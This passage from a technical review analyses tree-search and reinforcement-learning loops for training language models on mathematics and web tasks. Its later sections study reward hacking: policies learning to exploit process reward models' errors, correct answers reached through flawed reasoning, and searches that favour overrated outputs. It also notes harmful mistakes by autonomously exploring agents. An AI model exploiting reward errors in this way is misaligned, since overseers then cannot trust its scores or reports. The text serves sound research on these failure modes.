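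GPT-4 wrote some of the problems, modelling them on the MATH training set and on past AMC and AIME problems, and solved each one ten times. Guan and colleagues kept a problem if at least three of the ten solutions agreed. Since all four rounds used the same problems, GPT-4's contribution cannot explain why one round did better than another, but the system still depended on a stronger model for some of its questions and answers.

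A more serious difficulty is that the search settings changed in nearly every round. The PPM joined the search in the third round, and the fourth had a much larger search budget. More rollouts raise the share of solved problems even if neither model has improved. If each rollout independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 16 rollouts will solve it 15% of the time and 128 will solve it 72% of the time. The share of Olympiad-level problems solved rose from 62.2% to 80.6% in the fourth round, and some or all of that rise could come from the larger budget.

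The figures for separate difficulty levels also need some caution. Guan and colleagues divide the problems into grade-school, MATH and Olympiad level, but no fixed mixture of the three levels reproduces all four totals. Either some problems belong to none of the levels or one of the figures is wrong.

Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through all four rounds, which Guan and colleagues attribute to limited computing resources. The other three base models were trained once, on the fourth-round traces. They improved a lot, with the smallest Qwen model going from 51.2% to 74.8% on MATH without search. This shows that the traces are useful to other models, but it is little evidence that those models could have started the loop and improved through it themselves.

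### Why the run stopped at four

After the fourth round, about 73,000 problems remained unsolved, many of them written by GPT-4. Guan and colleagues checked a random 20 by hand and found that 19 had wrong reference answers. They concluded that the rest were not worth pursuing and ended the run.

The sample was small. With 19 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%, so as many as 18,000 of the unsolved problems could have been sound. The general conclusion still seems right. If so, the run ended because it ran out of usable problems while the scores were still rising, and it doesn't show where they would have levelled off.

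Wrong reference answers are another difficulty for a long run, because each extra rollout on an affected problem is another chance to reach the wrong answer and count as a success. The filter described earlier, which drops a GPT-4 problem unless at least half of its traces are correct, should catch most of these cases. But it also removes GPT-4 problems with correct reference answers if the search solved them only a few times in 128 rollouts. The fourth round's extra rollouts therefore probably added mainly human-written problems to the training set, and the policy probably trained on somewhat fewer problems than the 90.25% figure implies.

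### Two rounds of ReST-MCTS*

Zhang and colleagues claim that their method, ReST-MCTS*, continuously improves all three models they tried. They ran two rounds on the same problems, mostly from mathematics training sets. The table gives their 2024 results in per cent. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and C-Eval Hard consists of difficult questions from Chinese exams. Both are multiple choice with four options. Round 0 is the model before the loop, answering without worked examples.

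| Model | Round | MATH | GPQA Diamond | C-Eval Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0 | 20.76 | 27.27 | 26.32 | 24.78 |
| | 1 | 31.42 | 24.24 | 26.97 | 27.55 |
| | 2 | 34.28 | 27.78 | 25.00 | 29.02 |
| Mistral 7B MetaMATH | 0 | 29.34 | 27.78 | 9.87 | 22.33 |
| | 1 | 31.06 | 26.26 | 17.11 | 24.81 |
| | 2 | 24.40 | 28.79 | 26.32 | 26.50 |
| SciGLM 6B | 0 | 25.18 | 23.74 | 51.97 | 33.63 |
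| | 1 | 24.86 | 25.25 | 51.32 | 33.81 |
| | 2 | 23.90 | 31.82 | 51.97 | 35.90 |

Every model's average score rose in every round. The training problems were mainly mathematical, so the gains should be clearest on MATH, but only Llama improved on it in both rounds. Mistral gained 1.7 points and then lost 6.7, ending about 5 points below where it began. SciGLM lost a little in each round.

Mistral's average rose because its C-Eval score went from 9.87% to 26.32%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a model that scores under 10% probably often fails to answer in the expected form. The improvement may therefore have little to do with reasoning. SciGLM's average rose entirely because it answered 16 more of the 198 GPQA questions correctly.

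Even Llama's progress looks smaller when compared with few-shot prompting. When Zhang and colleagues put a few worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, it averaged 28.99%, almost the same as after two rounds of training without examples. On MATH, the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 20.76% to 30.00%, so most of the first-round gain could come from learning how to present a solution. The second round's 34.28% on MATH is a clearer improvement over the prompted model's 30.00%.

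For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also ran two loops without tree search, ReST-EM and Self-Rewarding. In Self-Rewarding, the model judged its own solutions. ReST-MCTS* had the highest average in both rounds for all three models. On MATH after two rounds, it was ahead of ReST-EM by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.5 for Mistral, but behind by 2.0 for SciGLM. Their table gives ReST-EM's first-round average for Llama as 17.22%, but the three scores beside it average 26.22%. With the corrected average, ReST-MCTS* leads by 1.3 points instead of 10.3.

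Mistral's decline has several possible explanations, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues, unlike Guan and colleagues, continued training from the previous round's policy, so damage from one round could carry over into the next. They also reused the same problems, which could have led to the kind of overfitting that Singh and colleagues suspected on APPS. This version of Mistral had already trained on a large set of mathematics solutions, and its own traces may have been worse than those solutions. ReST-EM and Self-Rewarding lowered Mistral's MATH score to around 24–26% in the first round, so tree search may only have delayed the decline.

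The value model seems to have improved more consistently than the policy. With the first round's value model, search on MATH failed to beat majority voting at some budgets. After further training, search beat voting at practically every budget and reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for voting. This resembles rStar-Math, where most of the later improvement was also in guided search.

### Loops that began without a larger policy

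*AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) kept more constant between rounds than the other experiments did. It used only 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with final answers but no worked solutions, and no larger model wrote any of the traces. The policy and value model shared one 7-billion-parameter network, with a separate output layer for each. The value layer was random at first and predicted close to 0, so the first search relied mainly on finished solutions that a program could check. In later rounds, the trained value layer scored unfinished solutions.

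Each round built ten search trees per problem and kept up to four correct and four incorrect traces from them. The correct traces trained the policy, and both kinds trained the value model. The number of correct traces stayed between 57,000 and 59,000 in every round, so a growing training set cannot explain the later gains. The main outside help was a pool of 20 worked examples, and each first-round prompt included two of them.

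Chen and colleagues report that accuracy generally rose with each round, on both familiar and unfamiliar test sets, and that later searches solved more of the hard training problems. They stopped when the gain from one round to the next had become small. The table shows the accuracy of the policy without search before and after the loop, in per cent:

| Starting model | Rounds | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
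|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3 | 40.7 | 59.4 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-7B | 3 | 59.7 | 73.5 | 33.2 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-7B, already fine-tuned on 27,000 solutions | 2 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 56.1 | 58.8 |

The last row shows that the gains depend heavily on the starting model. A model fine-tuned once on the 27,000 solutions produced by GPT-4 and people was already better on MATH than the untrained model was after three rounds of the loop. The loop then added only 2.7 points on MATH, though it added 6.5 and 6.3 points on two harder test sets. When the loop starts from a raw base model, much of a large improvement may therefore come from things ordinary fine-tuning would also have taught, such as how to lay out a solution and when to use Python.

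In AlphaLLM, Tian and colleagues did the reverse of the fixed-policy test in rStar-Math, updating the policy but leaving the reward models unchanged. They generated new problems for each round, 6,400 and then 7,900 for GSM8K. Over those two rounds, Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 73.7% without search and from 88.9% to 92.0% with search. On MATH they had the resources for only one round, with another 70-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 20.7% to 23.6% without search and from 48.7% to 51.0% with it.

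The reward models stayed the same, so the gains of 3.1 and 2.3 points with search must come from the policy. In rStar-Math, a better policy added a similar 2.4 points when the PPM was already good. In both systems, improving the policy helped much less when a strong search was already compensating for its mistakes.

The AlphaLLM results also show how much of the search's advantage the policy learned. On GSM8K, the search was originally 31.1 points better than the policy alone, and training raised the policy by 15.9 points, about half of that gap. On MATH, the original gap was 28 points, and training raised the policy by 2.9. By the reasoning of Anthony and colleagues, the policy should still have much to learn from further rounds, because the search's remaining advantage is so large. Tian and colleagues suggest that the policy did not learn more because it had too little data or because the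 base model could not learn fast enough. If the base model was the limit, more rounds of the same kind would bring only slow progress.

### A loop for a web agent

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to an agent that carries out tasks on websites. Each step in the tree is an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field, together with the reasoning behind it. A language model rates the possible actions at each point, since the only other signal is whether the whole task succeeded. The method combines these ratings with the search's Q-values to form pairs of better and worse actions, and trains the agent on them with DPO.

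On a real restaurant-booking site, Llama 3 70B initially completed 18.6% of the tasks. After training on data collected in one day without human supervision, it completed 81.7%, or 95.4% when it could also search while working. This gain is far larger than any in mathematics, but the figures compare the agent before and after the whole process, so they don't measure what a second round adds to the first. On such a narrow task, the low initial score may also come from a few repeated mistakes that a single round would fix.

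Repeating the loop causes problems on the web that it does not cause in mathematics, because each additional round involves more exploration of websites. A search needs to go back and try another action, and Putta and colleagues point out that real websites do not always allow this. They also warn that an agent exploring by itself can make harmful mistakes on sites that handle bank transfers or private information.

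### What a clean test would hold fixed

Let A(k, b) be the accuracy of a policy after k rounds, each with a search budget of b. The gain from repeating the loop is then

A(k, b) − A(1, k · b)

Both terms use the same total budget, but the second spends it all in one round with the original models. If the difference is zero, the extra rounds were no better than a bigger first search. Singh and colleagues made this comparison for plain sampling on MATH and found a difference of 1.6 points in favour of three rounds. The papers on rStar-Math, ReST-MCTS*, AlphaLLM and AlphaMath do not include this comparison among their main results, so the size of the gain for tree search remains unknown.

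The budget would have to count every generated token, including those in steps the search discards, as well as the reward model's computation. Both versions should use the same problems, with reference answers that someone has checked. Without that check, the longer run may stop, as rStar-Math did, when it reaches problems whose reference answers are wrong.

The starting model should write its own first-round traces. Each round should then train a fresh copy of that model, as in rStar-Math, on the same number of traces, as in AlphaMath. The test should also include a model that has already been thoroughly fine-tuned, because the AlphaMath results suggest that such a model gains least from the loop. Researchers should fix the number of rounds in advance and go well beyond four. If they stop when the gains become small, they can't tell whether accuracy would later have levelled off, risen again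 or fallen, as Mistral's did in its second round.

Separating the two models' contributions requires testing every round's policy with every round's reward model. Four rounds give 16 combinations, of which Guan and colleagues report seven. Running the loop with plain sampling instead of tree search, using the same number of tokens, would show whether any accumulation depends on search.

These differences are only a few points, so the size of the test set matters too. Using all 5,000 MATH test problems instead of 500 would reduce the standard error of a score near 78% from 1.9 points to about 0.6. Repeating each run with different random seeds would also help. AlphaLLM, for example, reports no error bars because of the cost. This many runs would be very expensive at the scale of rStar-Math. An experiment the size of AlphaMath's, with 15,000 problems and a 7-billion-parameter model, would be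 more practical.

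## Search inside reinforcement learning, and why DeepSeek gave up the separate loop

At about the time rStar-Math appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained without tree search. DeepSeek had tried a loop of search and retraining during R1's development but abandoned it. Other researchers have since used tree search inside reinforcement learning.

### What DeepSeek tried

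*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an attempt modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek prompted the policy to mark its reasoning steps with tags so that the search had places to branch. A pretrained value model guided MCTS towards answers for a set of problems. DeepSeek then trained the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process.

DeepSeek ran into two difficulties when scaling this up. First, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so the search space is far larger than in chess. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could trap the search in a local optimum, where it kept refining a mediocre approach because the limit kept it from reaching better ones. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, so its mistakes affect the solutions that the next policy learns from. DeepSeek found it hard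 to train a value model that could judge small steps, which made it hard to improve the system from round to round. AlphaGo's success had depended on that repeated improvement.

DeepSeek gives separate reasons for rejecting process reward models in reinforcement learning. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Finally, a policy trained with a reward model learns to exploit its errors, and retraining the reward model takes extra computation. These objections don't rule out using a process reward model in search. The model may be accurate enough to pick the best of eight candidates and still be a bad training target, because reinforcement learning keeps pushing the policy towards outputs the model scores too highly. DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking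 finished answers and helpful in guided search.

DeepSeek's short report on the failed search includes no ablation and gives no scores, search budget, number of rounds or model size. The model size could matter a lot. DeepSeek tried search early in the project, and its first experiments with plain reinforcement learning used models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which also failed to improve meaningfully on AIME. If the search experiments used the same models, the models may be why search failed. DeepSeek adds that its failures do not show that these methods cannot work.

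rStar-Math's gains over four rounds are evidence that they sometimes can. It had advantages that a general reasoning system lacks, including steps defined by blocks of Python code and rollouts checked against known answers. DeepSeek also reports that MCTS improves answers at inference when a pre-trained value model guides it. What it could not do was turn that advantage into repeated improvement through training.

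### Rewarding whole solutions

For R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the answer gives the reward. The policy writes complete solutions, and training makes the tokens in the good ones more likely and the tokens in the bad ones less likely. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 solutions to each question and gives solution i an advantage of

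A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the solution's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs tests. A second rule rewards the required format. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a value model to estimate how well the policy should do and compares each solution with that estimate. GRPO compares each solution with the other solutions to the same question, so it needs no value model. The reward comes from a fixed rule, so training needs no reward model either, and no part of the process has to evaluate an unfinished solution.

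This simplicity makes the feedback coarse. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a wrong step in a solution that ends correctly. As in STaR and ReST-EM, the policy also learns nothing from a question if all the sampled answers are wrong, because every advantage is then zero.

The method still worked very well on a large model. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 over 10,400 training steps. Its solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Some of the exploration that MCTS spreads over many branches now happened within a single solution. Researchers did not have to teach this by joining failed and successful branches by hand, because the reward applied to the whole solution, including any failed attempts.

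DeepSeek published no comparison of plain sampling and a search loop at equal compute, so R1's success does not show that plain sampling is better. A rough comparison is possible for small models. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B for about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, while rStar-Math's final policy scored 26.7% without search at test time. The rStar-Math policy started from a newer version of the base model and had help from larger models, so these scores don't show which method is better, but they give no sign that the search loop was worse at this size.

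Search might also improve R1 itself. The finished model solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on average with one attempt, but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. It could therefore solve some problems that it usually got wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* names majority voting and MCTS as ways to supplement the model's long reasoning.

The rStar series also turned to reinforcement learning later. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) presents a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason in a code environment with GRPO-RoC ("resampling on correct"), a variant of GRPO. Training starts with a stage that teaches instruction following without reasoning, followed by several stages of reinforcement learning. Neither MCTS nor a process reward model is among the method's main components, which suggests a change of approach but does not show that the researchers considered the earlier one a failure.

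### DeepSearch, step by step

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses MCTS inside RLVR to find solutions that ordinary sampling misses. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA's Nemotron project had already trained with 3,000 steps of RLVR. Further RLVR had almost stopped improving that model.

Searching every problem would have cost too much, so the policy first tried each one four times. DeepSearch kept only problems with a success rate below 25%, which with four tries means none succeeded. That left 13,658 problems. The search and the update then work as follows:

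1. The policy writes eight continuations of 256 tokens each from the current node. The search uses UCT to choose among these siblings and continues until it reaches a final answer or the maximum depth of 64 blocks.
2. A program checks the answers. If a path is correct, the search uses it to update the scores. If none is, the search uses the wrong path on which the policy was most confident, measured by low average entropy (the policy's uncertainty about the next token).
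3. The result, +1 or −1, travels back along that path. Block i on a path of l blocks receives the result multiplied by i/l, or by 0.1 if that is larger. A block that has been on a correct path keeps its positive score even if later paths through it fail, and a first success erases earlier penalties.
4. To choose where to continue, the search compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree instead of walking down from the root. It favours nodes whose parents have high scores, with a small bonus for depth.
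5. The policy trains on traces from the tree. The tokens in a block share an advantage of q − μ, where q is the block's score, compressed to lie between −1 and 1, and μ is the average result of all the finished paths.

This credit depends partly on a block's position in the path. On a correct path of four blocks, the scores before compression are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 after one visit, even if the choice of method in the first block decided the outcome. The protection in step 3 resembles the any-success labels described earlier, because a wrong block keeps a positive score if the policy recovers from it once.

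Wu and colleagues compared DeepSearch with continued training of the same model by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The scores are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks in 2025:

| Training after the starting model | Extra steps | GPU hours | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70 |
| DAPO | 325 | 326 | 61.78 |
| DAPO with a penalty for drifting from a reference model | 785 | 789 | 62.08 |
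| DAPO with the same penalty | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95 |

With about the same amount of computation, DeepSearch scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary training, and it beat the longest ordinary training run by 0.9 points with less than a fifth of the computation. Wu and colleagues also claim a 72-fold gain in efficiency, but that figure compares DeepSearch's 330 GPU hours with the 24,000 used to train the model it started from, and DeepSearch depends on that earlier training.

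The gain is small, and adding search was not enough to produce it. The first version of DeepSearch lowered the average from 61.70% to 60.27%, and its MATH score fell by more than five points. A new rule for updating the scores brought the average up to 61.38%, and giving each block its own credit raised it to 61.85%, only 0.15 points above the starting average. The rest of the gain came from changing how the advantages are scaled and from choosing nodes across the whole tree. None of these variants removed the filter for hard problems, so it is unclear how much that filter contributed.

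Choosing nodes across the whole tree improved the search itself. In a test on 1,200 very hard problems, the average score of a path rose from −0.82 with standard UCT to −0.65, with 10% fewer iterations. Each path scores +1 or −1, so the share of correct paths rose from 9% to 17.5%. Training on the most confident wrong paths gave 62.95% accuracy, compared with 62.09% for randomly chosen wrong paths. Wu and colleagues think confident mistakes reveal systematic errors and the others are mostly noise.

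### Credit from sibling branches

When two solutions share an opening and then diverge, the opening cannot explain why one succeeds more often than the other. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, use this to score steps without a reward model. The value V(s) of a step is the share of solutions passing through it that end correctly. Its reward is

R(s) = [(V(s) − V(root)) + (V(s) − V(parent))] / √n

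The first difference compares the step with all solutions to the question, and the second compares it with the point just before it. Here n is the number of solutions that pass through the step. Shared steps appear in several training traces, so dividing by √n keeps them from counting too much.

Suppose the policy has written 16 solutions to a question. Eight share an opening, after which four take step A and four take step B. Three of the solutions through A are correct, one through B is, and two of the other eight are. The success rate is then 6/16 = 0.375 for the whole question and 0.5 for the shared opening, which gives

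R(A) = [(0.75 − 0.375) + (0.75 − 0.5)] / √4 ≈ 0.31

R(B) = [(0.25 − 0.375) + (0.25 − 0.5)] / √4 ≈ −0.19

GRPO would reinforce step B in the one solution where it led to a correct answer. TreeRL discourages it in all four.

V(s) is a soft Monte Carlo label and has the same weaknesses as other such labels. It is especially noisy in TreeRL because, with the standard settings, most new branches contain only one solution, so their success rate is either 0 or 1. Hou and colleagues call these signals inherently resistant to reward hacking. This is partly true, because the policy has no learned scorer to exploit, but wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer still earns credit.

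TreeRL builds its trees by branching at uncertain tokens instead of using MCTS. It starts with six complete solutions, picks the two most uncertain tokens in each, and writes two new continuations from each token. This produces 30 solutions for roughly the tokens that 16 independent ones would take. With a larger budget of just under 80,000 tokens per problem, such trees contained a correct solution for 71.0% of 500 Omni-MATH problems, compared with 67.4% for plain sampling. Hou and colleagues found that MCTS did worse than plain sampling with equal compute, which supports DeepSeek's view that standard MCTS suits language models poorly.

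Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 44.5% over six mathematics and programming benchmarks when trained with these trees, compared with 41.6% after reinforcement learning on independent solutions. But the tree version also trained on almost twice as many solutions. When Hou and colleagues used only 16 of the 30, the average fell by 3.2 points, to about the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. The step-level credit therefore seems to have added little when both methods trained on the same number of solutions, although removing the comparison with the parent step from the full version lowered the average by 1.3 points.

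Tree-GRPO, the method in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives stronger evidence for the credit itself. It trains agents that answer questions using a search engine, and it branches their attempts at randomly chosen steps. Two trees, each with two added branches, contain six complete attempts in total but take about as much computation as four separate ones, because an added branch starts halfway through an attempt on average.

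The method adds two advantages for each attempt, one relative to its own tree and one relative to all the trees. Both apply to the whole attempt, but they still produce a step-level signal because attempts from the same tree share their opening steps. If one attempt succeeds and another fails, their advantages within the tree roughly cancel on the shared steps and remain on the steps that differ.

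For Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary GRPO scored 31.8% on questions that require combining several facts. Growing trees but comparing attempts only across all of them raised the score to 33.8%, so the additional attempts added two points. Also comparing attempts within each tree raised it to 36.8%. Comparing attempts only within each tree made training collapse, because three attempts are too few for a stable average. Training no longer collapsed with six added branches per tree instead of two.

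The advantage shrank when ordinary sampling had a larger budget. With a budget of two complete attempts per question, trees scored 31.6% and ordinary sampling 14.9%. With a budget of 16, the best tree setting scored 37.3% and ordinary sampling 33.9%. On questions that usually need only one lookup, trees gained two points or less at budgets of four and above. Small models also gained more than large ones. On questions that combine several facts, the Qwen models gained 7.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 5.0 at 3 billion, but only 1.4 at 7 billion and 3.5 at 14 billion.

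Work from 2026 still compares siblings but changes where to branch or how to pass credit upwards. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) samples four solutions per question, then adds two continuations from one selected point in each, for 12 scored solutions. It assigns credit the same way as TreeRL. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) grows a single tree per question and compares each branch with the average of the other branches at the same fork. It then passes a discounted share of that credit back to the steps before the fork. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), replacing the step-level credit with one advantage for the whole solution lowered accuracy and made the model use its tools less, but the reduced version still beat most of the other methods tested. As in Tree-GRPO, some of the benefit comes from the trees and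 some from the step-level credit.

### Paying for the search during training

In the separate loop, a policy trains on traces that an earlier policy wrote, and the search uses a reward model that stays fixed until the next round. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) points out that a fixed process reward model cannot adapt as the policy changes. TreeRL and Tree-GRPO avoid this mismatch by growing new trees with the current policy for each update, then discarding them, so no step scores carry over from one round to the next.

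DeepSearch is a partial exception because some of its training data comes from older policies, as in the separate loop. If the search solves a problem but the policy still fails it afterwards, DeepSearch stores the correct trace and reuses it later alongside fresh samples, which avoids repeating the search. By the fifth round, it had stored solutions for 2,894 of the 8,723 remaining problems.

Building new trees during training makes every model update wait for the search. Hou and colleagues report that generating their trees takes about twice as long as sampling independent solutions, even with a similar number of tokens, because the branches cannot start until the first solutions are complete. Standard MCTS is slower still, since it alternates between many short generations and updates to the tree. In DeepSearch, generating text takes more than 99% of the time spent on each tree, so faster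 search code would barely help, but better reuse of shared openings can. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), TreePO reduced the compute used for generation by up to 43% by storing the model's internal computations for an opening and reusing them for every branch.

The separate loop also produces training data and a reward model that can be reused. rStar-Math's final traces could train other base models, and its reward model could guide a search at test time. TreeRL and Tree-GRPO discard their trees and produce only a better policy, so anyone who wants a learned scorer to guide a later search has to train one separately.

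The published experiments with search inside RLVR are also small. DeepSearch used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest models in the TreeRL and Tree-GRPO experiments had 14 billion, compared with 671 billion for R1. In June 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* still described the use of search in reinforcement learning for language models as "a largely open research area". The documented final training of R1, a leading model of its time, did not use tree search. The research described here does not establish whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use tree search to train their closed models to reason in ordinary language.

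## How reward-model errors feed back into training

Guan and colleagues train a new process preference model (PPM) every round, and from the third round on, the previous PPM guides the search that produces the training data. A mistake in the old model can therefore reach the new one through the branches the search explores too little, the Q-values used as labels, and the weights the new PPM starts from.

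### How a mistake travels

A step that the reward model underrates gets fewer rollouts, which leaves less evidence to correct its score. Suppose a step's first rollout fails, while the step next to it succeeds half the time. With the constant c at 2, as in rStar-Math, and both steps starting with a value of 0, UCT returns to the failed step after their parent has had about five visits. If the PPM starts the failed step at −0.8 and the other at 0.8, UCT returns to it only after about nine visits. A problem usually gets 16 rollouts for its whole tree, so few steps below the top of the tree ever get nine visits. A sound step whose first rollout fails may therefore never be tried again.

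The old prediction also remains in the Q-value, because the search adds rollout results to it. From rollouts alone, a step that succeeded in two of three has a Q-value of 0.33, and a sibling that succeeded in one of two has a Q-value of 0. If the PPM predicted −0.8 for the first step and 0.8 for the second, the Q-values become 0.07 and 0.4, which reverses their order. When two steps have had one successful rollout each, only the old prediction determines which ranks higher. These Q-values then determine the preference pairs for the next PPM and the traces for the next policy. Most steps deep in a tree have too few visits for the effect to fade. The ablations that Guan and colleagues report do not compare Q-values with and without the prediction, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

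The new PPM starts as a copy of the newly fine-tuned policy, so it may well rate highly the same faulty steps that the policy is likely to write. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this as a general pattern in which a generator and an evaluator that share weights have correlated biases. Training on preference pairs can correct a shared mistake that often leads to wrong answers, but one that rarely changes the answer leaves few failures to learn from. Every round of rStar-Math fine-tunes the original Qwen model again, so the previous policy's weights do not carry over, but any misconception in the original model comes back each time.

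### What the answer check lets through

A program checks every final answer, so traces with wrong answers stay out of the policy's training set even if the PPM rates them highly. This rules out the crudest failures, such as a policy that learns to write impressive text with no solution in it.

False positives, traces that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, are a particular danger on hard problems. Suppose the policy finds a sound solution once in 1,000 rollouts and a false positive once in 200. The search has about a 9% chance of finding a trace that passes the check with 16 rollouts and about a 54% chance with 128, but on average five out of six passing traces are false positives in both cases. In its fourth round, rStar-Math ran its extra rollouts on unsolved problems, where the share of false positives is likely to be highest. The PPM cannot help much if only one trace passes,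 because there is no other passing trace to compare it with.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traces in the output of several search methods, including MCTS guided by a process reward model. Human readers marked a solution as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, misapplied a theorem, contained calculation errors that happened to cancel, or misread the problem. False positives persisted under every method, and a larger sampling budget did not reduce them. Filtering the solutions with another model was also unreliable, since even GPT-4o was poor at finding the flaws. The experiments tested finished models and did not retrain them on the results.

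A wrong reference answer damages the PPM more directly because it reverses the preference pairs, so steps that lead to the true answer are labeled as rejected. The rule that at least half of the traces must agree with GPT-4's answer should catch most of these cases. It fails on problems where the policy and GPT-4 tend to make the same mistake, which are also the problems where the policy most needs correcting.

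### Why more candidates mean bigger errors

A search compares many candidates and follows the one with the highest score. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because its score is too high, so the search selects overrated candidates more often than random sampling would.

Let n candidates have the same true quality q, and let candidate i receive the score q + e_i, where the errors e_i are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Each score is right on average. The highest one is not, because choosing it means choosing the largest error:

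E[max score] − q = E[max(e_1, …, e_n)] = s · m_n

Here m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal values. It is about 1.0 for 4 candidates, 1.8 for 16 and 2.3 for 64. With more candidates, the score rises but the true quality stays the same.

Real candidates differ in quality, so the search also gains something. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation t, the expected score of the winner splits into

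real gain = m_n · t² / √(t² + s²)

overrating = m_n · s² / √(t² + s²)

| Candidates | Overrating, equal quality | Real gain, t = s | Overrating, t = s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0s | 0.7s | 0.7s |
| 16 | 1.8s | 1.2s | 1.2s |
| 64 | 2.3s | 1.7s | 1.7s |

Half of the apparent gain is real when quality varies as much as the errors do, but only a fifth is real when the errors are twice as large as the differences in quality. A search with a mediocre scorer can therefore still find better steps, but its scores increasingly exceed the steps' true quality.

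If a scorer overrates all the candidates for a step by the same amount, the choice between them does not change. Errors cause problems when they are correlated from one judgment to the next. Suppose a scorer whose errors have standard deviation s picks the winner from 16 equal candidates, overrating it by about 1.8s on average. A second scorer with independent errors would, on average, rate the winner at its true quality. If the second scorer's errors are the same size but have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, it still overrates the winner by 0.8 × 1.8s, or about 1.4s. Averaging many such scorers does not help much, because with a correlation of r between any two, the standard deviation of the average's error never falls below s√r. Correlated errors are a concern here because each PPM is built from the policy, and later PPMs learn from trees that earlier ones guided.

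In this simple model, true quality never falls as the number of candidates, n, grows. With a real scorer it can fall, because some bad texts get very high scores. If one candidate in 1,000 has a feature that the scorer greatly overrates, a set of 8 includes such a candidate less than 1% of the time, a set of 64 about 6% of the time, and a set of 1,000 about 63% of the time. A search that works well with few candidates can therefore start to select nonsense when there are many.

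### What happens when the search gets bigger

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard account of over-optimization in 2022, based on experiments without tree search or repeated rounds. Chen, Wang and Qu summarize the finding that optimizing a learned reward hard enough first raises true quality and then lowers it. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same work that larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it.

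A search over reasoning steps guided by a flawed scorer can also lose its advantage over plain sampling as the number of finished solutions grows. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step and drops the rest. They measured how often at least one finished solution was correct. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead of plain sampling with one finished solution, behind it with 16, and about 5 points behind with 32. On MATH, it was nearly 30 points behind with 32. In a training loop, a problem supplies a correct trace only if at least one of its finished solutions is correct.

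The search fell further behind plain sampling as problems got harder. Guided by a value model, the search at 32 solutions was 3 points behind on the easiest level of MATH and 24 points behind on the hardest. The gap there was 33 points when the models had not trained on the hardest level. Yu and colleagues traced 77–89% of the failed searches guided by the value model to selection errors, in which the search had at least one workable partial solution at some step but discarded all of them. Both kinds of scorer started from the weights of the model that wrote the solutions, as the PPM does, but the experiment did not test whether this was the cause.

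Relying less on the reward model's scores, by choosing partial solutions at random with better odds for higher-scoring ones, raised the rate of successful selections on MATH by 3 to 6 points. A bad score should also affect MCTS less than it affects beam search, because MCTS can return to a branch if it has enough rollouts left.

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested MCTS with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and the process reward model made for it. Over 23 sets of problems, MCTS averaged 71.2% accuracy and choosing the best of eight complete solutions averaged 72.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but MCTS generated many more tokens. At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the reward model sometimes failed to pick a correct solution when there was one. Its scores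 had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier, so the search made its early choices using less reliable scores.

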